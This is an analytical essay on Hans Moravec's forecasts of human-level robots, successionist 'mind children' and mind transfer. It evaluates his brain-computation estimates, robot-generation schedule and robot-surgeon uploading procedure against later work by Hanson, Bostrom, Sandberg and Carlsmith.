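# Hans Moravec's forecasts of mind transfer and robot descendants, and what later forecasters kept of them

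## Who Hans Moravec was and what he forecast

Hans Moravec (born 1948) is a roboticist who worked for most of his career at Carnegie Mellon University. Between 1978 and 1998 he published a long forecast of what would happen once machines became as intelligent as people. He expected robots to match human beings by about 2040 and then overtake them. People would live for a time on the wealth of robot industries, and some would move their minds into machines. In space, former companies and former humans would compete outside human law. Moravec regarded the machines as humanity's offspring, called them "mind children", and was content for them to inherit the future. Economists, philosophers and AI researchers have since forecast worlds much like his, some after reading him and some perhaps not.

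### A working roboticist

Moravec moved from Austria to Montreal as a small child and at ten built his first robot from tin cans, batteries, lights and a motor, according to the curriculum vitae on his Carnegie Mellon site, *Hans P. Moravec*. In 1971 he went to Stanford, where John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, became one of his thesis advisers. For his doctoral project, he built a robot with a television camera, controlled remotely by a large computer, that could get through a cluttered obstacle course in about five hours. He finished the doctorate in 1980, moved to Carnegie Mellon and directed its Mobile Robot Laboratory until 2005. There he worked on ways for a robot to map its surroundings as a three-dimensional grid, and in 2003 he co-founded the company Seegrid to turn that work into industrial robots that steer by sight.

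The slowness of those early robots influenced Moravec's forecast. In the early 1970s, programs that proved theorems or did calculus performed about as well as college freshmen, while the best programs for controlling a robot arm took hours to find and pick up a few blocks. Moravec concluded that seeing and moving were much harder than this kind of reasoning, and that researchers' computers were far too weak for them. In *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, published in *Analog* in 1979, he complained that his colleagues had avoided acknowledging this weakness. If he was right, the arrival date of intelligent machines depended largely on the price of computing, which one could plot on a graph.

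Moravec also worked on space projects. In 1977 he published the mathematics of a "skyhook", an orbiting cable for lifting cargo off a planet. He told Dike Blair in *Interview with robotics scientist Hans Moravec* that the idea was McCarthy's, but the paper earned Moravec a citation in a novel by Arthur C. Clarke. He later advised NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory on robots for a Jupiter mission. This work makes it less surprising that his forecast about robots ends among the asteroids.

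### The texts

Moravec (1978) gave the first full version of the forecast in *The Endless Frontier and The Thinking Machine*. He wrote the essay at Stanford, but it was not published until January 1982, in an anthology edited by the science-fiction writer Jerry Pournelle. In it he already compared brains with computers and described self-reproducing robot factories in the asteroids, an operation that moves a mind into a machine, and a civilization that spreads outward from the sun "converting non-life into mind". He did not yet explain how people would live once machines had their jobs.

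*Mind Children* (Harvard University Press, 1988) made the same case at book length and was translated into six other languages. Moravec then wrote *Pigs in Cyberspace* (1992) for a talk to the American Library Association. It describes a far future in which the inhabited universe has become a computer network and minds earn their living inside it. *The Age of Robots* (1993), an early version of chapter 5 of his second book, explains how a fully automated economy could support the human population, which the 1978 essay had not done.

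Blair saw a draft of that book in about 1993, titled *The Age of Mind*, which Bantam planned to publish early the next year. Oxford University Press eventually published it as *Robot: Mere Machine to Transcendent Mind* in November 1998, according to Moravec's own list, though it is often dated 1999. The delay matters for tracing his influence, because a writer in the mid-1990s could have read the essay but not the finished book.

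### The forecast in outline

Moravec began by estimating the computing power needed to match the human brain. He compared the retina with computer-vision programs and estimated that the whole brain does the equivalent of ten trillion computer instructions per second. In *After Life*, an article he adapted from *Mind Children*, Moravec (1989) expected a supercomputer to reach that speed in a little over twenty years and a personal computer in forty.

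Moravec expected robots to use this computing power as it became cheap. He forecast a mass-produced, general-purpose machine, which he called the "universal robot", that would do in the physical world what a personal computer does with data. In the 1993 essay he described four ten-year generations of these robots and measured their computing power in millions of instructions per second (MIPS). The robots of 2000 to 2010, at 1,000 MIPS, would have the brainpower of a reptile and follow fixed programs. Those of the 2010s would learn from their own successes and failures, and those of the 2020s would rehearse a task in simulation before trying it. In the 2030s, at 3,000,000 MIPS, robots would reason and have the general competence of a human, and after that they would design their own successors.

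By then human labour would be worth very little. Moravec expected voters to tax the robot companies and pay the money out as pensions, with the retirement age gradually falling "towards birth". He described the result as "the long, comfortable retirement of the entire original-model human race". Robots would have no vote, and people would protect themselves by writing corporate law into the companies' software.

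Moravec expected that some people would want more than a pension and would choose to be rebuilt as robots. Because they could be dangerous to everyone else, he proposed allowing the full conversion only for those who left Earth. They would give up their legal standing as humans, their income, their vote and their right to live on Earth, and would receive enough money to set up a homestead in space. Companies would also move their research off the planet to escape taxes, and a space division would be left on its own if its parent firm failed. Moravec used the term "Ex" for both the former humans and the former companies.

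Moravec expected that from about 2100 the Exes would trade, merge, split up and sometimes eat one another. As the solar system filled, they would run out of empty territory and have to get more out of the matter they already held. He thought the best use of matter was computation, so he expected the machinery to spread outward as robots and then, behind the frontier, turn into something closer to pure thought. He did not expect Earth to stay separate forever. In his chapter-by-chapter synopsis of *Robot*, his second book, he wrote that people should give the machines every advantage and "bow out when we can no longer contribute". The view that it would be acceptable or good for machines to take humanity's place is now called successionism.

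In 1978 Moravec argued that competition would lead people to build their own replacements. He thought a country that gave up automation would fall to Soviet arms or to richer trading partners, and its ideals would be lost with it. If all of humanity gave it up, the species would stop growing, and sooner or later a virus, an asteroid or some worse accident would destroy it. The argument about countries is the stronger one, though it assumes that no authority could hold them all to the same limits. The argument about extinction is a reason not to give up automation permanently, but a much weaker reason not to delay it for a century, since most of the disasters he lists are very rare.

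Moravec was more confident in some parts of the forecast than in others. In the synopsis he calls intelligent machines a "near-term inevitability", barring cataclysm, but presents the arrangements for human retirement as suggestions, and he calls the tools available for seeing beyond that point "totally inadequate". He has since corrected his view of neural networks. In 1989 he wrote that they worked best on learning tasks fit for slugs, and he expected intelligence to come from robots that gained abilities a few at a time. According to Huxiu's *汉斯·莫拉维克：AI预言成真，但人类可能无法控制神经网络* (2026), a Chinese retelling of a recent interview, Moravec at 77 thinks AI is broadly on his schedule but admits he did not foresee how quickly neural networks would succeed. The account is second-hand, but the admission is consistent with what he wrote in 1989.

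### Where mind transfer comes in

Mind transfer means moving a person's mind from the brain into a computer. Moravec called it "transmigration" or "downloading", and later writers mostly say "uploading". It has two forms. In gradual replacement, small parts of a working brain are replaced one by one with artificial equivalents while the person stays awake. In scan-and-copy, a machine records the brain in detail, usually destroying it, and a computer then runs the record as a program. The operation Moravec is best known for, performed by a robot surgeon, is a gradual replacement.

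Moravec expected intelligent machines to come before mind transfer, rather than from copied brains. The 1978 essay first describes machines that surpass people, improve themselves and leave humanity behind "in a figurative cloud of dust". It then introduces transfer under the heading "An Alternative", for people with "very egocentric world views" who hope to live for eons and "don't take kindly to being upstaged by our creations".

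Moravec considered other remedies before mind transfer. He thought genetic engineering would produce only a robot made of protein, which is a poor material away from Earth, and that transplanting the brain into an artificial body would leave its intelligence fixed. The remaining option was to move the mind out of the brain. This requires a robot surgeon and a computer of human capacity, so machines must be well advanced before the first transfer. In 1993 Moravec still thought that directly imitating nervous systems would be a very slow way to achieve machine intelligence, because examining a working brain in detail is so tedious.

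Moravec did not think the course of history depended on mind transfer. In an essay published in 1988, he wrote that it "makes no ultimate difference" whether machines carry on the human heritage alone or together with "direct transcriptions of ourselves". He expected competition to reshape both until nobody could tell them apart. The economist Robin Hanson quoted this passage in a mailing-list post, *Re: Moravec article available* (2000), and said he "especially liked" it.

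### Two later ideas

Hanson is the chief author of what one may call emulation economics, the use of standard economics to predict a society whose workers are copyable minds. An emulation, or "em", is a computer model of a particular brain that behaves as that brain would. In *If Uploads Come First*, Hanson (1994) reversed Moravec's order and asked what would follow if copied brains arrived before an intelligence designed from scratch. Nine years of AI research had left him with the impression that designing such an intelligence might be one of the hardest tasks people would ever face. He predicted that copies would multiply until wages fell a long way, perhaps to subsistence level, just enough to keep a worker alive or an em's hardware running. He developed the idea at length in his 2016 book, *The Age of Em*.

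A multipolar scenario is a future in which many powerful agents compete and none controls the whole. The philosopher Nick Bostrom contrasts it with a "singleton", a single decision-making authority at the highest level that can prevent threats to its rule. Moravec's forecast is multipolar at every stage. Rivalry between nations leads to the development of the machines, antitrust rules on Earth break up any robot company that grows too large, and nobody governs space. The contrast affects how credible his forecast is, because a singleton could in principle stop the competition that drives it, or decide what sort of creature was allowed to win.

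### Evidence of influence

Others made similar forecasts. In *The Singularity*, the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge (1993) predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years and that the human era would end soon after. He presented the paper at a NASA symposium in Cleveland where Moravec also spoke. Marvin Minsky (1994), one of the founders of AI research, answered the title question of his article *Will Robots Inherit the Earth?* with "Yes, but they will be our children." He expected people to replace their brains piece by piece and to think a million times faster.

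People who shared meetings, magazines and mailing lists could easily pick up an idea and forget where it came from, or reach it separately. A resemblance between two forecasts is therefore weak evidence by itself that one influenced the other, and it helps to sort the evidence into three grades.

A citation or an acknowledgement is the firmest evidence linking a later writer to Moravec. Minsky names Moravec, adopts his phrase "mind-children" and lists *Mind Children* as further reading. Hanson thanks Moravec, among others, for comments on drafts of his 1994 article. Bostrom invited Moravec to write on computer hardware and the human brain for the first volume of the *Journal of Transhumanism* in 1998. Each of these establishes contact, but not necessarily influence. Hanson's thanks show that Moravec read the draft, but not which ideas, if any, Hanson took from him, and the article's reference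 list contains nothing by Moravec.

The evidence of influence is weaker when two writers describe the same mechanism but there is no documented link between the passages. In Moravec's *Pigs in Cyberspace*, minds that cannot pay for their memory and computing time shrink and disappear. In Hanson's article, a copy that runs out of money faces eviction from its artificial brain. The magazine *Extropy* printed Moravec's piece in 1993 and Hanson's in 1994, so Hanson may well have seen Moravec's. But an economist who imagined minds living on rented hardware would probably have had the same idea independently.

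Explicit rejection is another kind of evidence, because a writer who names Moravec's idea and rejects it certainly knew of it, and shows where the two forecasts differ. A disagreement that names nobody is weaker evidence. Hanson warned in 1994 that banning uploads "into space, the seas, or the attic" might be ill-advised, and Moravec had proposed something very like the ban into space the year before. Hanson may have had Moravec in mind, but he did not say so.

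## The estimate of when computers would match the brain

Moravec's dates depend on how much computing a brain does and how fast computing gets cheaper. He could estimate the fall in price from a graph of past machines. To estimate the brain's computing, he needed a piece of nervous tissue whose job engineers already knew how to program, and the retina was the best candidate.

### The retina calculation

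The retina is a sheet of nerve cells at the back of the eye, half a millimetre thick and less than a square centimetre in area. About 100 million photocells detect the light. Other cells average their signals over patches of the image and pick out spots, lines and motion. A million ganglion cells then send the results down the optic nerve, each reporting on its own patch about ten times a second. Computer-vision researchers had spent twenty years writing programs to find the same features in television pictures, and Moravec put the cost at 100 instructions or more for each result. The sum is then simple:

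1,000,000 outputs × 10 per second × 100 instructions = 1,000,000,000 instructions per second

Moravec's estimate for the retina was 1,000 MIPS, about the speed of the Cray 2, the fastest commercial supercomputer of the late 1980s. The brain has about 1,000 times as many neurons as the retina but 100,000 times the volume, because retinal neurons are smaller than average. As a compromise, Moravec multiplied the retina figure by 10,000, which gave ten trillion (10¹³) instructions per second for the whole brain.

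Ten years later, in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec (1998) dropped the compromise, scaled by volume alone and got 100 million MIPS, or 10¹⁴ instructions per second. He checked this figure against Deep Blue, the IBM machine that had beaten the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, the year before. Deep Blue examined 200 million positions a second, and an ordinary chess program needs about 16,000 instructions for each, so Deep Blue's chess play was equivalent to about 3 million MIPS, a thirtieth of his figure for the brain. Moravec thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. The check is weak because nobody has measured that fraction, and a tenth or a hundredth would have sounded just as plausible.

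The weak step is the scaling from retina to brain. Anders Sandberg, who later wrote a study of brain emulation with Bostrom, objected in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (1998) that the retina is flat and highly optimized, while the cortex is a dense three-dimensional network that may do far more. He roughly counted the signals passing between columns of cortical cells and got 10¹⁶ a second, a hundred times Moravec's figure. Moravec replied that what matters is the final computation, "not the fuss in doing it". He admitted that his figure was too high if the retina does more computation for its size than ordinary brain tissue, and too low if it does less.

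The estimate also assumes efficient programs that do the work of a thousand neurons at a time without simulating any of them individually. Spread over 100 billion neurons, 100 million MIPS allows each neuron 1,000 instructions a second, which Moravec thought was probably too little to simulate a real neuron. His estimate is therefore about when a machine might think as well as a person. Running a copy of somebody's brain would probably take a much more powerful computer.

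### From computing power to dates

In 1989 Moravec found that the cost of computing had fallen a thousandfold every twenty years since the start of the century, or tenfold about every 6.7 years. The Cray 2 was 10,000 times too slow to match the brain, and on that trend the gap would take about 27 years to close, until about 2015. Moravec wrote "a little over twenty years", which is too short for his trend. Typical desk computers were a million times too slow and would take forty years to catch up, until just before 2030.

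In a bolder forecast from 1978, Moravec compared the brain with the PDP-10, a computer that many AI researchers used, and concluded that the brain was about a million times more powerful. He based this on 40 billion neurons that could each switch a thousand times a second. He also tried an early version of the retina method, but miscalculated 10,000 operations a second as 3 million an hour instead of 36 million. With that error corrected, the method gives about twelve trillion instructions a second for the whole brain, close to the figure he published ten years later.

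In 1978 Moravec thought that the price of computing fell tenfold every five years, and he expected a ten-million-dollar machine of human capacity by the end of the century. He based his date for "truly smart machines", 2010, on an analogy with evolution. Evolution took about 300 million years to get from the first neurons to worms, another 300 million to reach simple vertebrates, and 300 million more to reach humans. Technology had produced electronic switches by 1920, computers by 1950 and "semi-intelligent" machines by 1980, so the next thirty-year step ended in 2010. The analogy is loose because the steps are equal only through the choice of milestones. The prediction was wrong, since no machine in 2010 had anything like general intelligence.

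Moravec (2004) recounted these changes in *Robot Predictions Evolution*. In 1974 he thought an Apollo-scale project could reach a trillion operations a second, his first estimate for the brain, in about ten years for a few billion dollars. By the end of the 1970s he was thinking of a supercomputer in about twenty years. By the mid-1980s he expected ten trillion operations a second in a $10,000 computer by 2020 or 2030, and by the late 1990s a hundred trillion in a $1,000 computer by about 2030.

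Moravec's date for human-level hardware moved from the mid-1980s to the late 2020s mostly because he assumed a smaller budget. The budget fell from a few billion dollars to $10,000, a drop of between five and six factors of ten, which takes roughly 35 years to make up on the trend he used in 1989. The tenfold larger estimate of the brain's computing power adds another seven years. Together, these changes account for nearly all of the delay.

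Computers reached the speeds Moravec had estimated for the brain on time or early. By the early 2000s several supercomputers could do more than ten trillion operations a second, and in 2004 Virginia Tech reached that speed by connecting 1,100 Macintosh computers at a cost of about six million dollars. The largest supercomputers of the late 1980s had cost ten million or more, so the gap that should have taken 27 years to close took about 16. Growth had sped up, with computing power per dollar doubling every two years until about 1980, every eighteen months in the 1980s and every year in the 1990s. In a 2005 postscript to *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), Bostrom noted that IBM's Blue Gene/L had reached 260 trillion operations a second and so passed Moravec's higher estimate too.

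The price of computing also fell nearly as fast as Moravec had forecast. Grace (2015), of the research group AI Impacts, compared prices with his 1997 graph, which implied about one dollar for a billion floating-point operations (simple arithmetic on decimal numbers) per second. She found a price of about three dollars, a delay of less than two years if prices halve yearly. By 2020, the V100 graphics chip performed about a hundred trillion such operations per second for roughly $10,000, according to Carlsmith's *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020). That is ten times the computing power Moravec had expected $10,000 to buy by 2020 or 2030. The price would have to fall another tenfold for the same power to cost $1,000, which would happen by 2027 even on his slow 1989 trend.

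### Four generations of robots

Computing power alone would not give a robot any skills, so Moravec proposed a sequence of four robot generations that would acquire them. In 1993 he gave each generation a decade, a processor speed and a new ability. He raised the speeds in *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind* (Moravec, 2000).

| Generation | Dates given in 1993 | MIPS, 1993 | MIPS, 2000 | Comparable animal | New ability |
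|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2000–2010 | 1,000 | 5,000 | Lizard | Getting about, finding and handling objects |
| Second | 2010–2020 | 30,000 | 100,000 | Mouse | Learning from success and failure |
| Third | 2020–2030 | 1,000,000 | 5,000,000 | Monkey | Rehearsing actions in a simulated world |
| Fourth | 2030–2040 | 3,000,000 | 100,000,000 | Human | Reasoning |

Moravec's 1993 figures are inconsistent. Three million MIPS is three trillion instructions a second, less than a third of the ten trillion he gives for the human brain in the same essay. His 2000 figures correct this. In slides for the 2000 article, *Robots*, he also moved his schedule later, with competence comparable to that of larger mammals not arriving until 2030.

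In the 1993 scheme, each generation of robots does on board the computing that factory supercomputers did for the previous generation. First-generation robots run fixed programs, and supercomputers of about 100,000 MIPS do the learning for them in advance. If such a robot fails in a cramped kitchen, its owner has to rearrange the kitchen or get new software. A second-generation robot can learn on the spot, so it finds its own way round the problem after a few false starts. The factory designs this robot's conditioning system safely by testing candidates in simulation, using models built from real robots' experience. A third-generation robot has the simulator on board, so it can practise a job in simulation and usually succeeds at the first physical attempt. Factory machines do the abstract planning for this generation, and that moves on board in the 2030s.

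Moravec put reasoning last even though he thought it was the easier skill. Animals have competed at seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, and large parts of the brain have become very good at both. Abstract thought is perhaps less than 100,000 years old, and people do it badly, which is why weak computers could match them at chess. But the reasoning programs of his time worked on small sets of tidy facts that people had typed in, and could not connect those facts to the things they described. His example was a medical program that, given the symptoms of a broken-down car, would probably prescribe an antibiotic. He expected the AI industry to keep improving such programs separately until robots had simulators good enough to give them an orderly description of the real world. The programs would then gain common sense from a machine that could already find a knife or fill a bath.

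Language models acquired common sense by a different route. These programs are trained mostly on text, and they learned how the everyday world behaves largely from what people had written about it. By late 2026 the best of them could hold fluent conversations, prove conjectures that had been open for decades, and often finish programming jobs that would take a skilled person more than a day. Broad reasoning therefore came some years before the 2030s and did not require robots that could keep house.

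Moravec's second account of the order in which computers would match human abilities has held up rather better. In 1998 he imagined those abilities as a landscape that computers were slowly flooding, with arithmetic in the lowlands, chess and theorem proving in the foothills, and locomotion, hand-eye coordination and social interaction on the peaks. Computers did match people at theorem proving before hand-eye coordination. He had expected conversation, a large part of social interaction, to take about as long as walking and grasping, but computers matched people at that early too.

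Robots have lagged behind Moravec's forecasts. In *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 4*, Moravec (1998) described a small vacuum cleaner with twelve cameras and a 1,000-MIPS computer that would memorize a new home in three dimensions. The robot vacuum cleaners sold a few years later were much simpler. Moravec (2003) wrote that they had "insectlike minds just sufficient to feel their way around a floor". He still hoped for a person-sized universal robot, able to do almost any simple chore, by about 2010, but nobody sold one.

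Something like Moravec's universal robots has begun to appear in factories, where he expected them to start. Carmakers have tried out humanoid robots in their plants, but on narrow jobs, and more than ten years after the end of the decade in which he expected the first generation. He also expected reasoning programs to be added last, to robots that were already competent. Instead, the reasoning programs came first, and researchers have been experimenting with language models as controllers for robots that are still clumsy.

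By Moravec's own measure, a shortage of computing power cannot explain the delay. His lizard-class robot needed 5,000 MIPS, and the $10,000 chip of 2020 was about 20,000 times faster. Either the retina calculation badly understates the computing power needed to see and handle things, or the robots lacked something other than speed.

### Why hardware did not supply the software

The main objection to the method is that a computer as fast as a brain does nothing useful until somebody writes or trains the right program. Moravec began his answer with the history of AI, whose slow progress in its first decades critics often cited against him. He argued that AI had failed for thirty years because its computers were only about as powerful as an insect's brain. Between 1960 and 1990, he pointed out, computers in general became a hundred thousand times more powerful, but an AI program still ran at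 about 1 MIPS. As funding shrank, laboratories had moved from machines costing millions of dollars to workstations costing about $10,000, which offset the gains in speed. After 1990 the power available to each program doubled yearly, reaching 500 MIPS by 1998, and computers began to read print, recognize speech and drive across country.

The argument made Hanson more hopeful about AI, but he found two gaps in it. First, the fields where progress had followed computer speed, such as chess and speech recognition, were the ones many AI researchers had avoided because they seemed to need fast machines. Those researchers worked on problems where they thought programs lacked knowledge, which a faster processor does not add. Second, he asked whose computer mattered. If progress depended on the machine on a typical researcher's desk, funders could speed it up by firing most researchers and buying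 supercomputers for the rest.

Moravec responded to the suggestion about firing researchers with a small model. It assumes a thousand researchers who each cost $100,000 a year, as does each one's 100-MIPS workstation. The price of computing halves every year, and human-level AI needs 100 million MIPS. The workstations reach that speed in year 20. If half the researchers go and the rest have twice the computing power, the date becomes year 19. If only ten remain, each with a $10 million machine, it becomes year 14. Moravec doubted that ten people could do enough trial and error in that time. Hanson replied that the model left out the point at issue, which was how the rate of discovery depends on the number of researchers and the speed of their machines. He added that if extra workers never got in each other's way, the best plan would be to stop all research until the hardware became cheap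 enough, then hire millions of people.

Moravec also argued from evolution. Natural selection produced intelligence through small, useful steps, in what he reckoned was no more than 10¹⁸ trials, including every creature that failed. He thought engineers could retrace those steps faster, with sales of commercial robots funding each one. The argument gives some reason to think that the software is possible and can be reached gradually, but much less reason to expect it within a few decades of the hardware.

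Machine learning has since weakened Hanson's distinction between problems that need speed and problems that need knowledge. Training uses computing power and data to produce a program that nobody could have written by hand, so a faster machine can, in effect, yield more knowledge. But training takes far more computing than running the finished program. Carlsmith gives the example of an image classifier that uses about ten billion operations to label one picture but took about a billion times as many to train. A computer that could run a human-level mind might therefore be much too small to train one. This helps explain why broad machine reasoning came two decades after supercomputers passed ten trillion operations a second, around 2000.

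Moravec partly anticipated this. He expected factory supercomputers a thousand times more powerful than a robot's own computer to do the training, and he noted that every customer's copy of a program is "born" fully educated. But he thought nobody would devote a twenty-million-dollar machine to making one artificial human when real ones were so cheap, and that AI would have to wait for artificial brains costing about $1,000. David Villa, another commentator on the 1998 paper, answered that such a machine could help design cheaper and better ones. A simpler answer follows from Moravec's own remark about copies. One expensive training run can serve millions of users, so a company can afford to spend far more on it than any single worker costs. Carlsmith cites a 2020 report that training a leading AI program could take a month and cost $100 million.

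An essay for the Foresight Institute set out the alternative to Moravec's gradual schedule. If AI depended on a missing idea, someone might find it when hardware for a human-level mind was already cheap, and capable machines would then appear suddenly. Neither version quite fits what happened. Hardware that matched Moravec's estimate was available for years without leading to general intelligence, but the methods that finally worked needed enormous computers for training. Moravec was right that scale mattered more than most of his colleagues believed, though he was less successful at predicting what the computers would be used for.

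### Later estimates of the brain's computing power

Later writers mostly kept Moravec's method of comparing a brain with a computer and extrapolating a trend, but fewer relied on the retina. Bostrom took Moravec's 10¹⁴ as a lower bound. For an upper bound, he multiplied 100 billion neurons by 5,000 synapses each, 100 signals a second and 5 bits a signal, and rounded the result to 10¹⁷. He expected the best supercomputers to pass the lower figure between 2004 and 2008 and the upper one between 2015 and 2024. He also noted that the lower bound assumes a short program can replace a thousand neurons, which requires knowing what those neurons do, and researchers might learn that only after building a human-level AI.

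Carlsmith, a philosopher then working for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, consulted more than thirty experts and compared four methods. He gave less weight to Moravec's approach, partly because it is uncertain how much computing a full replacement for the retina would need and partly because the rest of the brain may work differently from the retina. He preferred to count the operations needed to model neurons well enough to reproduce their contribution to a task. A simple model of a firing neuron takes 13 operations per millisecond, or about 10¹⁵ a second for the whole brain. A more detailed model of the electrical currents in each cell takes about 10¹⁷ a second for the whole brain. Carlsmith concluded that 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations a second was a plausible range, that 10¹⁵ would more likely than not be enough, and that there was less than a 10 per cent chance of needing more than 10²¹.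 Both of Moravec's figures are near the bottom of the plausible range.

Recent work has not narrowed the range of estimates much. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) adopts Carlsmith's 10¹⁵ as its benchmark for a human mind. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) uses 10¹⁶, with a hundredfold spread around it, because the question of how much computation a brain does "has no canonical answer". *High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain* (2025) gives a higher range, about 10¹⁷ to 2 × 10¹⁸, largely because it assumes that neurons fire as fast as they physically can, a thousand times a second or more. Real neurons fire far less often, so this estimate is better read as an upper limit for that type of model.

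The disagreement has a limited effect on forecasts of when intelligent machines will arrive. A hundredfold error in the brain estimate moves the date by about thirteen years on Moravec's trend of a thousandfold increase every twenty years, and by less than seven years at the pace of the 1990s.

Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 study *Whole Brain Emulation* estimated how much computing it would take to copy a particular brain at different levels of biological detail. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS* lists their estimates: 10¹⁸ operations a second for a network of spiking neurons, 10²² if the model includes the cells' electrical behaviour in detail, and 10²⁵ if it includes their chemistry. They expected a million dollars' worth of ordinary computers to reach the lowest of these figures in 2042 and the highest in 2087. Forecasts that copied brains will arrive before designed intelligence,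 such as Hanson's, therefore depend on which level is enough. According to the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, this is not yet known.

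## The operation that moves a mind into a machine

Moravec described the robot surgeon's operation in *Mind Children* and again in *After Life*. Most people who later worked on copying brains wanted to scan a dead brain and build the copy afterwards rather than replace a brain gradually, partly because a dead brain keeps still.

### The robot surgeon

The patient lies in an operating room, fully conscious, with only the skull under anaesthetic. A nearby computer is powerful enough for a human mind but has no program to run. A robot surgeon opens the skull and lays a hand on the surface of the brain. The hand carries many microscopic instruments, and a cable connects it to the computer.

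The surgeon scans the top few millimetres of the brain. Magnetic resonance gives a three-dimensional chemical map of the tissue, and small antennas pick up the pulses passing between its neurons. The surgeon uses these measurements and a thorough knowledge of how human brains are built to write a program that models the top layer, then feeds the program the same inputs as the living tissue. The patient and surgeon compare the program's output with the tissue's. A screen highlights the differences, and the surgeon adjusts the program until hardly any remain.

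Next the patient gets a push-button. While the patient holds it down, electrodes in the hand override the layer's neurons and send the program's signals to the rest of the brain. The patient presses and releases the button a few times and should notice no difference. Once the patient is satisfied, the surgeon makes the connection permanent. The old tissue still responds to its inputs, but nothing uses its output, so the hand cuts the cells loose and sucks them away.

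The hand then sinks a fraction of a millimetre and starts on the next layer. The program for that layer exchanges signals with the first program and with the remaining tissue. A human brain is about 150 millimetres wide, so the surgeon would need a few hundred passes at half a millimetre each. At the end the skull is empty and the hand rests in the brainstem. The surgeon lifts the hand out, and the abandoned body goes into spasms and dies. After a moment of quiet and darkness, the patient opens the eyes of a new body, which the patient chose and the computer now controls.

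Later writers often misremember the procedure. *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) calls it a "neuron-by-neuron replacement", but Moravec's surgeon works layer by layer. Strout's short web page *Uploading by the Moravec Procedure* (1994) correctly describes the layers and adds that the complications "boggle the mind". The difference matters because, with a few hundred layers, each one contains hundreds of millions of neurons, and the surgeon has to get them all right at once. A cut at a fixed depth also slices through many cells whose branches reach further down.

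### Where the operation could fail

To model a layer, the surgeon has to know how its neurons connect, and the thinnest parts of those connections are about 50 nanometres (millionths of a millimetre) across. Magnetic resonance cannot show anything so small in living tissue, because water molecules drift during the measurement and blur all detail finer than about 7.7 micrometres, roughly 150 times the width of those parts. The brain also moves. Measurements cited by Sandberg and Bostrom show that a cat's brain shifts by 0.1 to 0.3 millimetres with each heartbeat and by up to almost a millimetre with each breath. The surgeon's hand would have to follow this movement to within a small fraction of a cell's width.

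Moravec's surgeon can make up for some of what the scan misses by comparing signals. Anyone who scans a dead brain has to infer how strongly each connection worked, while the robot surgeon can observe the living tissue at work. But the comparison covers only what the tissue happens to do during the operation. Tissue that stores a patient's half-forgotten French, for example, might give little sign of it in that time. According to the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, passive recordings are often not enough to pick out one model from the many that would fit.

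The push-button works only if the electrodes can override every connection that leaves the layer. The best present-day probes record several thousand neurons at once, far short of the hundreds of millions needed. Electrodes also cannot deliver neuromodulators, chemicals that neurons release to change how other neurons respond. By 2008 researchers knew of more than 200. Some spread through the surrounding tissue. Dopamine can act 20 micrometres from where a neuron releases it, and one gas can act up to 0.2 millimetres away. The hand would have to release the right chemicals onto the cut surface and detect those coming up from below. It would also have to supply the programs with data on hormones in the blood. All of this has to happen in real time because the living tissue keeps working at its own speed.

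Moravec relies on the patient for the last check, but patients can be poor judges of changes in their own brains. His essay *Dualism Through Reductionism*, about the same kind of operation, describes people whose surgeons had treated their epilepsy by cutting the corpus callosum, the thick bundle of fibres that joins the two halves of the brain. They seemed to notice no change, and only special tests revealed that they could not pick out a brush with the left hand after reading the word "brush".

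A quick press of the button cannot test learning either. Lasting changes in the strength of connections between neurons take minutes to hours, and neurons grow and withdraw branches over months. A program that reproduced a layer's signals perfectly but never changed would pass every test in the operating room, and the patient would discover only later that they could not form new memories.

Small errors could also build up. By the time the surgeon reaches the hundredth layer, the tissue there is receiving signals from 99 programs instead of the original neurons, so no undisturbed brain is left for comparison. If each of 300 layers kept 99.9 per cent of whatever matters and the losses multiplied, the finished copy would keep about 74 per cent. At 99 per cent a layer, it would keep about 5 per cent. Real errors might partly cancel out, and living tissue can adapt to small faults, so these figures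 only illustrate how accurate each layer may need to be. The surgeon could guard against drift by recording the whole brain before the first cut, but a recording that good would provide most of what scan-and-copy needs.

### Moravec's other routes

In *Dualism Through Reductionism*, the surgeon works on clumps of about 100 neurons instead of layers. It models a clump, fits tiny relays between the clump and the rest of the brain, and gives the patient a button that switches them. Mistakes would be smaller and easier to undo, but the operation would take far more work. A brain of 86 billion neurons has 860 million clumps, so at one a second the operation would last 27 years. Since each neuron has thousands of connections, a clump might also need hundreds of thousands of relays. The layered version in *Mind Children* saves time by treating a vast number of neurons at once.

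Moravec also lists alternatives for people who dislike surgery, several of which appear in *Mind Children*. In one, a machine scans the whole brain in a single pass, without opening the skull, and builds a new person from the record. This is the gentlest form of scan-and-copy because the original survives, but that also makes it harder to argue that the patient has been transferred.

Another of his alternatives needs no brain scan. A person carries a small computer for years, perhaps worn like a pair of glasses, which watches, listens and learns to predict what its owner will do. Eventually it can fool the owner's friends on the telephone, and when the owner dies it takes over in a mechanical body. Sandberg and Bostrom doubt that a record of someone's life could hold enough information to reproduce the brain. They put a lifetime of recording at less than 2 × 10¹⁴ bits, while the brain has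 at least 10¹⁴ connections, each of which could join any of about 10²² pairs of neurons. Just listing which pairs are joined would take more than 25 bits per connection, which adds up to over ten times the size of the recording.

The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* distinguishes a "simulation", which matches what a brain does, from an "emulation", which does so by the same internal steps. Its example of a simulation is a language model trained on somebody's diary. The model could reproduce the writer's style and opinions, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it would probably invent one. Moravec could reply that a good mimic does not need the same wiring, but the diary model is an example of where such a mimic would fail.

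For a third group of patients, Moravec proposed cutting the corpus callosum and connecting both ends to an outside computer. At first the computer would only pass messages between the two halves of the brain. By monitoring these messages, it would learn to think as the two halves do, begin to add messages of its own, and take over lost functions as the brain aged. He found a still slower version in Vinge's novel *True Names*, in which a senile woman connected to a computer network writes programs to replace her abilities as they fail. In these routes, the machine must learn a person's inner life from traffic on a few channels, so like the mimic it has too little information, though the shortage is less severe.

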